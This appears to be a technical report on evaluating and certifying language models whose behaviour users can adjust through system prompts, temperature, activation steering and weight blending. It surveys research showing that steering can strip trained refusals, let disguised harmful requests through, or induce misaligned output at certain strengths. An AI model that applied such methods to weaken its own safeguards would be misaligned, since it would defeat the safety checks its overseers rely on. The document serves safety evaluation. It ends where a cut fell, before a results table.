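# Evaluating and certifying AI models whose behaviour can be adjusted after release

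## What has to be evaluated when a model's behaviour is adjustable

A large language model is a neural network that writes text. Training produces its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Before release, the developer usually evaluates the model by sending it a collection of requests, grading the responses and reporting a score, such as the share of responses that gave dangerous help. Other people can still change the model's behaviour afterwards without retraining it. A deployer, meaning a company that builds a product on the model, can give it standing instructions called a system prompt. Some products let users pick a tone, and some let programmers choose how random the wording is. Anyone who holds the weights can also blend them with those of a related model, or alter the network's intermediate calculations while it runs.

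Each of these adjustable parameters is called a dial. A setting, written λ, gives a position for every dial, and the range is the set of all settings that a deployer or user can reach. The default setting is the one the developer ships, and usually the one the developer evaluated.

The failure rate R(λ) is the probability that the model at setting λ responds unacceptably to a request drawn from a stated distribution. To measure it, an evaluator has to decide what counts as unacceptable, which distribution to draw requests from and which λ to use. The tolerance ε is the highest failure rate the evaluator accepts. If the default setting fails 1% of the time and ε is 5%, the default is within tolerance, but other settings could still exceed it. To extend the result to them, the evaluator needs either more measurements or a reason to believe that R changes slowly with λ. A certificate is a statement,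 either proved or made with a stated confidence, that the failure rate is within tolerance at specified settings, and the difficulty is covering many settings.

### Why a score belongs to a setting

A model's response y to a request x is a random draw from a distribution p(y | x, θ, λ), where θ stands for the weights and λ for the adjustable setting. Changing λ changes the distribution, even though θ stays the same. For measurement, two settings of one model are therefore two different sources of text. They may behave almost identically, but evaluators have to check whether they do.

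OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal tic in the company's models, which had begun to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. The habit was concentrated among users who had selected ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which worked through a system prompt asking for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that in the rest of the traffic. These are production figures, not a controlled comparison, so part of the gap may come from the people who choose such a personality and the things they ask about. This habit was harmless, but if a worse behaviour had followed the same pattern, testing only the default personality would have badly understated it for Nerdy users.

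The investigation also found that creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, even though OpenAI had rewarded the creature metaphors only when training under that prompt. The company retired the personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5, which never shipped with it, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had without Nerdy. Withdrawing a risky setting therefore does not necessarily undo the effects of its training on other settings, so evaluators need to test the remaining settings separately.

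Reasoning effort, a setting that governs how many tokens a model spends on a request, is a more practical example. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for programmers who use the company's Claude models, lists five levels, from "low" to "max". Anthropic warns that at the low level, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, stop early or skip a check in long agent prompts. A safety evaluation might well count a skipped check as a failure.

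The same effort level can mean different things on different models. Anthropic calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Claude Sonnet 5, and it moved the default from high on Claude Opus 5 to medium on Claude Opus 5.5. A programmer who leaves the parameter out and switches between these Opus models therefore changes the effort level as well as the model. Anthropic advises developers to run a new sweep of effort levels on their own evaluations when they adopt a new model.

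### The dials

Blending works on the weights themselves. Let θ₀ be the weights of a base model, and let τᵢ be the difference between θ₀ and the weights of a version that someone has trained further for a particular purpose, such as medical conversation. The blended model has weights

θ = θ₀ + Σ wᵢτᵢ

where wᵢ is the mixture weight of component i. With a single component, w = 0 gives the base model and w = 1 gives the specialised one. At w = 0.45 the result is a network that nobody trained and, unless the evaluator picked that value, nobody tested.

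Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text. If h is the activation at some layer, the steered model continues its computation with

h + αv

in place of h. Here v is the steering vector, a direction associated with some trait, and α is the steering strength. At α = 0 nothing happens, a larger α pushes harder, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, describes a simple way to find v: run about a hundred prompts through the model twice, the second time with the words "respond tersely" appended, and subtract one set of activations from the other. A costlier method trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to pick out recurring patterns in the activations. Researchers call these patterns features, and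 each one can serve as a direction to steer along. What happens to a model's safety as α grows is a matter for measurement, and the effects can be large.

Temperature acts at the last step. For every token that could come next the network computes a score, and z is the list of those scores. The probabilities are softmax(z/T), which means that token i has probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

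where T is the temperature. A low T concentrates probability on the highest score, and by convention T = 0 means always taking the top token. Take two candidates, one acceptable and one not, with the unacceptable one 4 points behind. At T = 0.5 the model picks it 0.03% of the time, at T = 1 it does so 1.8% of the time, and at T = 2 the figure is 11.9%. The weights and the scores are the same in all three cases.

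A system prompt is harder to write as a formula. It is a choice s from a set of texts, and the model computes p(y | s, x) instead of p(y | x). The set has no useful bound, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of just twenty tokens, most of them gibberish, and real system prompts are much longer. There is also no text halfway between two system prompts, whereas if a model behaves well at T = 0.6 and T = 0.7, it is at least meaningful to ask about T = 0.65. *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, in which the interpretability company Goodfire promoted steering to programmers, makes a similar contrast between the continuous space of features and discrete prompting. A deployer can make the set of system prompts finite by approving a list of texts and blocking all others.

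With one dial of each kind, a setting is λ = (w, α, T, s).

### Who can turn them

The range of behaviour to evaluate depends on who can adjust the model. A developer that keeps its weights private can make any of the adjustments, while its customers can make only those it allows. If the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can make all the adjustments the developer can.

ChatGPT is the most familiar example of a model whose behaviour users can adjust. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists four characteristics that can each be set to More, Default or Less: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. These settings arrived in December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Users can also choose from seven base styles: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. The menus alone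 therefore allow 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations. Users can also write custom instructions in free text, which makes the set of possible configurations unbounded.

OpenAI tells users that changing the personality does not change what ChatGPT can do "or the safety rules it follows". This makes the company's intention clear, but as a claim about failure rates it would mean that R is the same, or nearly so, at every style, and OpenAI gives no measurements alongside it. The settings also affect one another. For example, a saved memory that asks for seriousness may override a playful personality, so an evaluator can't predict how a combination will behave by adding up the effects of its parts.

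By contrast, many programmers can no longer set temperature. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a request must omit temperature unless reasoning effort is "none", a level that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have. Customers therefore cannot adjust temperature on those two models, and can adjust it on GPT-6.1 Terra only when reasoning effort is "none". Anthropic dropped the parameter with Claude Opus 4.7, according to the model-routing service OpenRouter, and the restriction still holds in Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. Google tells developers to remove temperature from requests to its newer Flash models.

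On one of those models, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the service ignores any custom temperature. A tester who varies the temperature from 0 to 1 on that model will measure the same setting each time, and could mistake the flat failure rate for evidence that temperature doesn't affect failures. On open models, the temperature setting does take effect and has a wide range. The hosting company EmpirioLabs, for example, lets customers of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 set any temperature from 0 to 2.

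Steering has mostly been limited to people who have a model's weights. As Goedecke points out, someone who uses a model through an API (a programming interface to a model on the developer's machines) cannot access its activations unless the developer provides a way. Anthropic did so briefly. Its *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) recalls how turning up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge. Anthropic's experimental Beta Steering API of 2024 then gave selected outsiders access to a subset of Claude's internal features. Anthropic barred them from using it in production systems or customer-facing apps, and from steering to cause harm or bypass Claude's ethical training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek* also described it as a research preview.

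Goodfire went further and sold steering as a service, Ember, which it launched for two of Meta's open Llama models. Customers could edit a model's features and save the result, which Goodfire's *Quickstart* called a model variant and which is a setting in this report's terms. The company suggested that deployers adjust features separately for each customer segment and give end users their own sliders. According to Goodfire's *Our approach to safety*, the company removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour before release. That narrows what an evaluator has to cover, but some combination of the remaining features might still produce the same conduct. By February 2026 Goodfire had deprecated the API.

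A provider cannot withdraw a dial from weights that people have already downloaded. In February 2026, Guide Labs released the weights of *Steerling-8B*, a model built for steering. Its internal representation passes through about 33,000 concepts that the developers labelled and about 100,000 more that the model found in training. A user can amplify or suppress specific concepts without retraining. If each concept is a dial, there are nearly nine billion pairs of dials, not counting the positions each dial can take. Guide Labs proposes to replace thousands of safety training examples with explicit steering of concepts. If a deployer did that, part of the model's safety would depend on the dial settings, and someone with the weights could reverse them.

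How much the steering dial adds to the range of behaviour is debatable. Goedecke thinks most of its uses are easier to achieve by prompting. If so, a product that accepts free text already has most of that range without steering. But readers of his post pointed out a worrying exception for evaluators, which is that steering can remove a model's trained refusals in ways that prompting cannot.

Settings can also change during a conversation. Programmers can change both the instructions and the effort level between turns on Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI lets them change the effort level on GPT-6. Five effort levels over ten turns give 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible sequences. To keep the arithmetic manageable, the definitions below assume that settings stay fixed throughout a conversation.

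### Average, share and worst case

Once there is a range, "the failure rate" of a product is ambiguous. An evaluator may want any of these:

- the average failure rate over the range, A = E[R(λ)], with λ drawn at random from the range;
- the share of settings above tolerance, S = P(R(λ) > ε), with λ drawn in the same way;
- the worst failure rate, W = max R(λ), over every λ in the range.

The average supports a claim about total harm. If people's settings are spread as the evaluator assumed, A multiplied by the number of requests is the expected number of bad responses. The share supports the claim that a setting picked at random would pass the evaluation with probability 1 − S. Only the worst case supports the claim that the product is within tolerance at every setting. A deployer who has not yet chosen a setting would want that claim, as would a regulator who expects some users to look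 for the bad settings.

A and S depend on how the evaluator draws λ. Drawing uniformly gives every part of the range equal weight. Drawing in proportion to use gives little weight to settings few people use, which may include the one causing trouble, as with Nerdy, which produced 2.5% of responses. The evaluator has to state which distribution applies, and usage can change after release. W doesn't depend on this distribution, but it does depend on where the range ends. For example, raising the maximum temperature from 1 to 2 can raise W but never lower it.

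Each quantity limits the others, but often only weakly. If W is within tolerance, S is zero and A is within tolerance too. A limits S through Markov's inequality, S ≤ A/ε, so an average of 1% with a tolerance of 5% guarantees only that no more than a fifth of the settings fail. A small A or S puts no useful upper bound on W, because an arbitrarily small region of the range can contain a setting that fails every time.

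### The four-dial assistant

A numerical example makes the differences concrete, and gives the various methods of evaluation a common problem to solve. Imagine an assistant that a company has built on open weights, with these dials:

- a mixture weight w between 0 and 1;
- a steering strength α between −2 and 2;
- a temperature T between 0 and 1;
- a system prompt s, one of 20 that the company has approved.

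The tolerated failure rate is 5%. The assistant fails on 1% of requests at every setting except when α exceeds 1.5, w is between 0.4 and 0.5, T exceeds 0.8, and one particular prompt of the 20 is in use. When all four conditions hold, it fails on 20% of requests. The evaluator knows the dials and the tolerance but does not know that this combination of settings causes more failures.

Draw settings uniformly, with each prompt equally likely. The conditions on α, w, T and s then hold with probabilities 0.125, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05. The product is 0.000125, so the bad region is 0.0125% of the range, or one setting in 8,000. This gives

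S = 0.0125%
A = 1% + 0.000125 × 19% ≈ 1.002%
W = 20%

An evaluator who reported the average would have a figure almost indistinguishable from that of an assistant with no bad region at all.

A failure that appears only when several dials hold particular positions together is an interaction, and its order is the number of dials involved. This one has order four. Suppose the default is no steering (α = 0) and a temperature of 0.5. An evaluator who starts there and moves one dial at a time, returning each to its default before moving the next, will measure a 1% failure rate every time, because at least one of α and T is always outside its dangerous positions. Fixing the dangerous prompt and averaging over all positions of the other three dials gives 1.05%, which would be very hard to tell from 1% in a test of ordinary size. Real failure regions are unlikely to be boxes with sharp edges, and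 they would be easier to find if the failure rate rose gradually towards them.

The harm this region causes depends on how many requests use settings inside it. Deployers adjust the settings until the product suits them, then give the same settings to all their customers. If one of them settles on α = 1.6, w = 0.45, T = 0.9 and the wrong prompt, a million requests to that product yield 200,000 bad responses. If a million requests were instead spread uniformly over the range, about 125 would fall inside the region and produce 25 bad responses, compared with roughly 10,000 from everywhere else. In that case, a company that wanted to reduce harm would do better to lower the 1% rate of bad responses outside the region.

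## Steering vectors: what changes as the strength goes up

In the four-dial assistant, steering does no harm until its strength α passes 1.5. With real steering vectors, a higher strength usually brings out more of the intended trait, but it also changes other traits. Some effects grow for a while and then reverse, so an evaluator who tests only two or three strengths can miss the most harmful one.

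### How developers build and apply the vector

To build a steering vector for a trait such as joy, a developer collects some texts that show the trait and some that don't, runs them all through the model and records the activations at one layer. If μ₊ is the average activation for the joyful texts and μ₋ the average for the others, the steering vector is

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Researchers call this method difference-in-means. Averaging cancels much of what varies from text to text, such as the subject, and keeps what separates the two groups, including accidental differences. If the joyful texts happened to be shorter, v would point towards brevity as well as joy.

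*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) used 500 generated passages that showed a trait and 500 for contrast. Another model wrote the passages that showed the trait. The contrasting passages either showed the opposite trait or were text that the model under study produced from an empty prompt. These two choices of contrast give different vectors, and so different controls, even if the developer labels both "joy".

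For every token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. The developer adds the steering vector v, multiplied by the strength α, to this stream, often at a middle layer, and at every token or only the last one.

The strength α has no common unit. Doubling the length of v and halving α does not change the steered model. Some researchers rescale v to length one, while others keep its natural length. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested strengths up to 200, but other experiments stop at 1.5. A certificate that covers "strengths up to 2" is therefore meaningless unless it also specifies the vector, the layer and the tokens.

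### The theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out the effect of α in a simplified language model. They assume that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly, that each trait has a separate set of tokens, and that each context shows only one trait. The model has no layers between the steered activations and the step that scores the next token. These assumptions don't hold for real language, where most traits share tokens with others, but they make it possible to isolate what α does.

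For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after contexts that show the trait, minus its average log-probability after the contrasting contexts. A token with a high M is typical of the trait. In the simplified model, steering adds αM(z) to the token's score, so its probability becomes

p_α(z) = p₀(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p₀(z′) exp(αM(z′))

where p₀ is the probability without steering and the sum runs over all tokens. Differentiating the logarithm gives the rate at which the token gains or loses:

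d log p_α(z) / dα = M(z) − M̄(α)

Here M̄(α) is the average of M over tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token's probability rises with α while its M is above this average and falls once the average exceeds its M. The average also rises with α, because probability keeps moving to tokens with higher M, so most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall. The only exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, whose probabilities always rise, and those with the lowest M, whose probabilities always fall.

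Take three tokens with M equal to 3, 2 and 0, and starting probabilities of 1%, 9% and 90%:

| α | Token with M = 3 | Token with M = 2 | Token with M = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 11.4% | 37.7% | 51.0% |
| 2 | 41.0% | 49.9% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 68.5% | 30.7% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 85.8% | 14.1% | under 0.1% |

Suppose the middle token begins an unacceptable answer. Testing only at α = 0 and α = 4 would show probabilities of 9% and 14% for that token, and miss that it reaches 50% at α = 2.

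The probability of a trait is the sum of the probabilities of its tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, for the trait the developer is steering towards, this probability rises with α along an S-shaped curve. But if none of a trait's tokens has the highest or lowest M, the trait's probability goes to zero as α becomes very large in either direction, so it must peak at some strength in between, which need not be α = 0. Safety evaluators often care about traits of this kind, which are neither the target of the steering nor its opposite.

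The theory also covers the general quality of the model's predictions. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Near α = 0, steering raises it by approximately

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ α² Σⱼ πⱼ Varⱼ(M)

where πⱼ is how often context j occurs and Varⱼ(M) is the variance of M over the tokens that could follow it. The increase is quadratic, so halving a small strength cuts the cost to a quarter.

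The approximation fails at large strengths. Real models rescale their activations to a standard size before scoring tokens, and when α is very large, αv is much larger than everything else in the activation. The output then hardly depends on the prompt, and cross-entropy levels off. At α = 200, the most likely next tokens under a joy vector included "happiness" and "laughter", whatever the user had asked.

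In experiments on eleven language models and twelve traits, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the predicted peaks in token probabilities. They also found that cross-entropy rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction, then flattened. The share of responses that another model judged to show the target trait mostly followed the S-shape. In the exceptions, punctuation sometimes became the most likely next token and the text degenerated. The theory gives evaluators a good idea of which shapes to expect, but they can't get R(α) from it, because the failure rate depends on whole responses, and a behaviour such as refusal can't be defined by a set of words.

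### Steering one trait moves others

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured side effects across a wide range of behaviour, using five steering methods on three open models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B). Three methods find a direction by difference-in-means, and two use principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most. Some methods add the direction to the activations and others remove it.

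The researchers steered one behaviour at a time: harmfulness, two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias. After each intervention they tested the model on everything else. Their 17 datasets included GPQA, a set of expert-level questions; TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions; DarkBench, which tests for manipulative chatbot habits; and TwinViews-13k, which asks the model to choose between left-leaning and right-leaning opinions. They summarised the side effects in a quantity called entanglement,

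E = √( (1/n) Σ (y′_d − y_d)² )

where y_d and y′_d are the scores on dataset d before and after steering, and n is the number of datasets that the steering did not target. Squaring makes gains and losses count alike. It also lets a large local change look modest: if one score out of sixteen moves by 40 points and the rest stay put, E is only 10.

The 2026 conference version of *SteeringSafety*, which has 18 datasets, reports the worst degradation, up to 76%, in social behaviours. This group covers flattery, favouring particular brands, claiming human-like traits and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. Steering to reduce refusals lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%. Steering to reduce hallucination shifted models' political views, with effects ranging from 21% to the right to 19% to the left.

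In the 2025 experiments, Siu and colleagues found that steering against one kind of hallucination made Gemma more left-leaning and Llama more right-leaning. Results from one model would therefore have misled a developer about the other. Reasoning scores hardly moved, with entanglement below 2% in every case, so a developer who reran only the reasoning benchmarks would have concluded that the steering had no side effects.

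Some of these side effects have a geometric explanation. Researchers have found that a model's tendency to refuse corresponds roughly to a direction in its activations. If a steering vector v is at an angle θ to that direction, adding αv shifts the activation along the refusal direction by α|v| cos θ, so the shift grows in proportion to the strength α. Even at 80 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular, the shift is about 17% of the length of αv.

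Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, using vectors for traits such as openness, which have no obvious connection to refusing. On six models, some vectors made the model refuse harmful requests more often and others less often, by tens of percentage points in the extreme cases, and a trait's name was a poor guide to its vector's effect. In the condition with the clearest effects, overlap with the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the differences between vectors in five of the models, but almost none in the smallest.

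But overlap explains only part of the changes in refusal. When Li and colleagues removed the overlapping part of each vector before steering, the changes shrank by only 11% to 25% on average, depending on the model. Later layers may recreate the removed part, or refusal may involve more than one direction. One vector that overlapped positively with refusal also sharply increased the number of harmless requests that the Qwen models refused.

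Vectors built for everyday purposes can have the same problem. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards answering more readily, and separately towards replying in JSON, a standard data format. On Gemma-7B, refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of replies in valid JSON rose from 69% to 81%. On average across the three models, both kinds of steering also reduced refusals of harmful requests.

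Ordinary checks may not reveal such a change. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, applied five methods to four models that refused too many harmless requests. On Llama-3.2-3B, the share of suspicious-looking but harmless requests that the model answered rose from 68% to between 84% and 100%, depending on the method. General knowledge, mathematics, fluency and refusals of plainly harmful requests mostly held up. But every method made every model less likely to refuse harmful requests when the researchers disguised them.

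Goyal and Daumé found a similar pattern when they steered models to rely on a supplied document over their own memory. The steered models followed relevant documents better and still answered well without a document, but irrelevant passages misled them more easily. In both experiments, the damage was to behaviour closely related to the trait being steered, and it appeared only when the requests differed from those used to build and tune the vector.

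*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) is the widest comparison so far. It evaluated 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models with 15 metrics. It scored how strongly each response expressed the intended concept on a scale from 0 to 2, and averaged eleven measures of damage into a single figure. As strength rose, the intended effect and the damage generally grew together. At its selected strength, one recent steering method raised concept expression by 1.30 points on the larger model, with an average degradation of 0.12 after rescaling.

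No activation-steering method beat prompting on this trade-off, because any that expressed the concept more strongly also did more damage. That fits Goedecke's view that most uses of steering are easier to achieve by prompting, although the ranking depends on weighting the eleven measures equally. However, steering can be adjusted continuously and can produce some very strong effects.

Yang and colleagues also built vectors from English examples and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With difference-in-means on the smaller model, concept expression rose by 0.31 points on a two-point scale, both in English and in the other languages. Relevance to the user's instruction, also scored on a two-point scale, fell by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages. The loss in relevance was larger outside English for 11 of the 13 methods compared. Testing only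 in English would therefore confirm that steering works but understate this loss.

### When a stronger dose reverses the effect

Testing only the ends of the range of α is unsafe, because published sweeps show that side effects don't always grow steadily with α. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores it wasn't aimed at, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed these gains. This is consistent with the finding that steering raises cross-entropy, because a model can become slightly worse at predicting text in general while doing better on one benchmark.

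The benefit of steering can also shrink as the strength goes up. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) steered reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, towards safer behaviour. They computed a separate direction for each of twenty safety principles, such as privacy and child safety. In tests on two models, α = 2.0 worked best, cutting the unsafe rate from 60% to 15% on the smaller model and from 80% to 40% on the larger one. Weaker steering had little effect, and raising α to 2.5 reversed part of the improvement.

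Harm can also rise and then disappear as the strength increases. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studied vectors derived from models fine-tuned on a narrow set of unsafe examples. When Qwen3.5-27B was steered, the share of responses that were both harmful and coherent was 0.32% at α = 1 and 37.38% at α = 2.5, then fell to 12.78% at α = 3 and zero at α = 5. With a tolerance of 5%, the model would have passed at strengths 1 and 5 but failed at 2.5 and 3.

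The harmful-response rate was zero at α = 5 because almost none of the output was coherent. Average coherence, on a scale of 100, had dropped from 94 at α = 1 to 4, and only 4 of the 313 responses were coherent enough to count as harmful. A grader looking only for harmful content would give this setting a perfect score, though the product would be useless. Li and colleagues found the same problem in *Chain of Risk*, where one way of applying the vectors produced degenerate text that still received favourable safety scores. The definition of an unacceptable response therefore has to specify how to treat gibberish, or the evaluator has to report coherence next to the failure rate.

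Cao and colleagues also found almost no harmful responses without steering. They recommend that safety evaluations assess the steering a developer deploys as well as the weights. Their results are evidence that an evaluation at α = 0 can miss a severe problem. The results don't show that steering in general makes models harmful, since vectors derived from a model fine-tuned on safe examples didn't cause a comparable increase in harmful responses.

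### What an average curve hides

All these curves average over requests, and steering can help on some requests while doing harm on others. Suppose a model fails on 2% of requests of every kind, and steering removes all failures from nine-tenths of the requests but raises the failure rate to 20% on the remaining tenth. The average is still 2%, so a plot of R(α) would show no effect.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) showed how large this variation could be in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used multiple-choice questions to test vectors for 40 behaviours on two chat models, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they fitted a line to the model's preference for the target answer as the strength increased. For several behaviours, the slope was negative on almost half of the questions, meaning that steering pushed the model away from the target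 answer.

Some of the variation was unrelated to the behaviour. A model could be easier to steer when the target answer was option A than when it was option B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the options when building the vector. The models are now old and real requests are rarely multiple-choice, so we can infer little about a current product from the proportion of one half.

Later work suggests that the variation will persist. In the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the context, so a strength just below the peak for one request can be well past it for another. The experiments in *Chain of Risk* also support this, because choosing the safety directions separately for each request worked much better than applying all of them to every request. The cross-language results of Yang and colleagues show that the unwanted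 effects of steering can also differ between whole groups of requests.

An evaluator can send the same requests at every strength and count how many outcomes change in each direction. Because responses vary randomly, a single changed answer may be noise, so the evaluator needs several responses per request to tell whether the strength caused the change.

### Whether careful tuning avoids the side effects

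A developer could argue that these problems come from badly chosen strengths, and careful selection does help. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the largest strength before the text degenerates, then searching below it for the strength that produces the most of the target trait while keeping the rise in cross-entropy within a budget. Siu and colleagues filtered out candidate directions that changed the model's output too much on ordinary instructions. When they switched the filter off, entanglement increased in most cases and often more than doubled.

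Tuning the strength protects only what the developer measures, however. Goyal and Daumé tried five strengths and balanced answers to harmless requests against answers to harmful ones, and one of their methods removed the part of the vector that affected justified refusals. Disguised requests still got past the steered models more often. A quality budget can also miss harmful responses, because a response can be both fluent and harmful, as many were at α = 2.5 in the experiment by Cao and colleagues.

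Conditional steering is a more promising answer. The system applies the vector only when a check on the activations, called a gate, indicates that the request calls for it. If the gate opens on a share g of requests, the failure rate splits into two parts:

R(α) = (1 − g) R_closed + g R_open(α)

When the gate stays closed, the model runs as it would without steering, so R_closed doesn't depend on the steering strength α. Changing α can therefore move the overall failure rate R by at most g, the fraction of requests on which the gate opens. If the gate opens on 2% of requests, changing α can move R by at most two percentage points.

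*Chain of Risk* adds the steering direction for a safety principle only when the activation is closer to the average for unsafe examples than to the average for safe ones. This gating reduced the unsafe rate by 45 percentage points on the smaller model and 40 on the larger one. Adding all twenty directions every time reduced it by only 5 points on the smaller model and 25 on the larger. The comparison probably overstates the value of choosing the right directions, since adding all twenty at the same strength α can also push the activations much further.

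Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compared safety steering methods that differ in how selectively they intervene. On one set of prompts that Qwen3-8B had originally answered safely, the unsteered model refused about 25%. Always-on steering towards refusal raised that rate to 96.5%, and steering gated by the prompt raised it to 49.0%. TRACE, which edits only the tokens whose activations match patterns linked to harmful responses, left it at 25.4%. Across three models and two datasets, TRACE changed this refusal rate by at most 1.2 percentage points.

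TRACE's selectivity made it less effective at stopping attacks. On prompts from the same dataset that had originally led Qwen3-8B to give harmful answers, always-on steering cut the attack success rate from 87% to zero, while TRACE cut it to 31%. In three of the six combinations of model and dataset, the chosen strength also missed one of the four quality limits that Garg and colleagues had set. They evaluated refusals and text quality, but not whether political views or flattery shifted.

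Gates can also open on the wrong inputs. Siu and colleagues found that conditional steering usually gave a better balance of benefit and side effects, but that it worked poorly for reducing bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the gate and so opened it too often. On Llama-3.1-8B, conditional steering against one kind of hallucination still made the model more biased and less moral. The bound of g on the total change holds only for the distribution on which the evaluator measured g, and a user who learns what opens the gate can open it every time. On the current evidence, conditional steering can make side effects much smaller, but evaluators still need to measure them, and also to record and test the gate's threshold.

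### Choosing the strengths to test

When a product ships with one fixed strength, the evaluator should test it at that strength, with the same vector, layer, tokens and gate that customers will get. A result at α = 0 or at a nearby round number is not a substitute.

If users can adjust the steering strength within a range, the evaluator needs to test strengths inside the range as well as at both ends, and on both sides of zero if negative steering is possible. Behaviour can change a lot between nearby strengths. In the sweep by Cao and colleagues, the rate of harmful responses changed by almost 25 percentage points between α = 2.5 and α = 3, which is five times the tolerance of the four-dial assistant. Unless the evaluator can bound how fast R changes between two tested strengths, passing at both is weak evidence that the model would pass at the strengths between them.

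Testing every strength thoroughly takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to begin with simpler measurements. Token probabilities, the share of responses showing the trait and the coherence of the text can show where behaviour changes quickly or reverses. The evaluator can then collect most of the graded responses at those strengths, with tests that include disguised requests, other languages and behaviours that the vector was not meant to affect. The developer can cap the dial to exclude strengths at which the text degenerates.

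For the four-dial assistant, varying α from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.25 gives 17 strengths. Two of them, 1.75 and 2, are high enough to cause problems, but only when the other dials change too, so a sweep of α alone would miss the bad region.

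## Mixture weights: testing blends of models

The four-dial assistant fails often only when its mixture weight w is between 0.4 and 0.5. An evaluator who tests only the two source models, at w = 0 and w = 1, will miss the problem. Real blends can also behave worse than both of their source models. About 30% of the language models on a well-known public leaderboard were blends, according to the doctoral thesis *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026). Making a blend takes no training data and sometimes no graphics processor, so a deployer can easily create a model that nobody has evaluated.

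### Averaging two networks

Take two models of the same design, with weights θ_A and θ_B. Linear interpolation averages each pair of corresponding numbers:

θ(w) = (1 − w)θ_A + wθ_B

If A is the base model θ₀, the blend is θ₀ + wτ, where τ is the difference between B and the base model, which researchers call B's task vector. If there are several specialised models and their mixture weights wᵢ sum to one, the base model cancels out and the blend is a weighted average of the specialised models, Σ wᵢθᵢ.

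Averaging makes sense only if corresponding weights play the same role in both models. Suppose a tiny network has two weights, a and b, and returns abx for an input x. It returns x both when a = b = 1 and when a = b = −1, but averaging those weights gives a = b = 0, which returns zero for every input. Large networks have a similar problem, because swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves the output unchanged. Two networks trained from different random starting points can therefore learn the same function with their neurons in a different order. Models fine-tuned from one base mostly keep the base model's arrangement, which is part of the reason why, as Crisostomi explains, they are much easier to average.

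A shared ancestor makes a good blend more likely but doesn't guarantee one. The output depends on the weights through many nonlinear steps, so the failure rate at w = 0.5 need not lie between the rates at the two ends. Researchers often describe the problem in terms of a loss barrier,

B = max over w of [ L(θ(w)) − (1 − w)L(θ_A) − wL(θ_B) ]

where L is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. If B is positive, some blend has a higher loss than a straight line between the endpoints would predict.

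In *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of failure so that developers could stop others from blending their models. They worked with adapters, small sets of weight changes added to a base model. Their training method keeps the loss low when the adapter is added at full strength and raises it when the adapter is multiplied by any other factor. On eight image-recognition tasks, the protected adapters averaged 88.1% accuracy, the same as ordinary ones. But accuracy collapsed when the researchers rescaled an adapter, and blending a protected adapter for traffic signs with an ordinary one for cars damaged performance on both tasks. Ordinary developers don't train their models to fail like this, but the experiment shows that a blend can perform badly even when the models at both endpoints perform well.

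### A sweep from a base model to its instruction-tuned version

In October 2025, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended base models with versions that their developers had trained to follow instructions and behave safely. This later training tends to make a model overconfident, and the researchers wanted to undo some of that. They also ran two safety tests on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. One used ToxiGen, a dataset of subtly hateful text, and a higher score is safer. The other, WMDP, measures knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, so a lower score is safer. Here are some of the results, with w as the weight of the instruction-tuned model:

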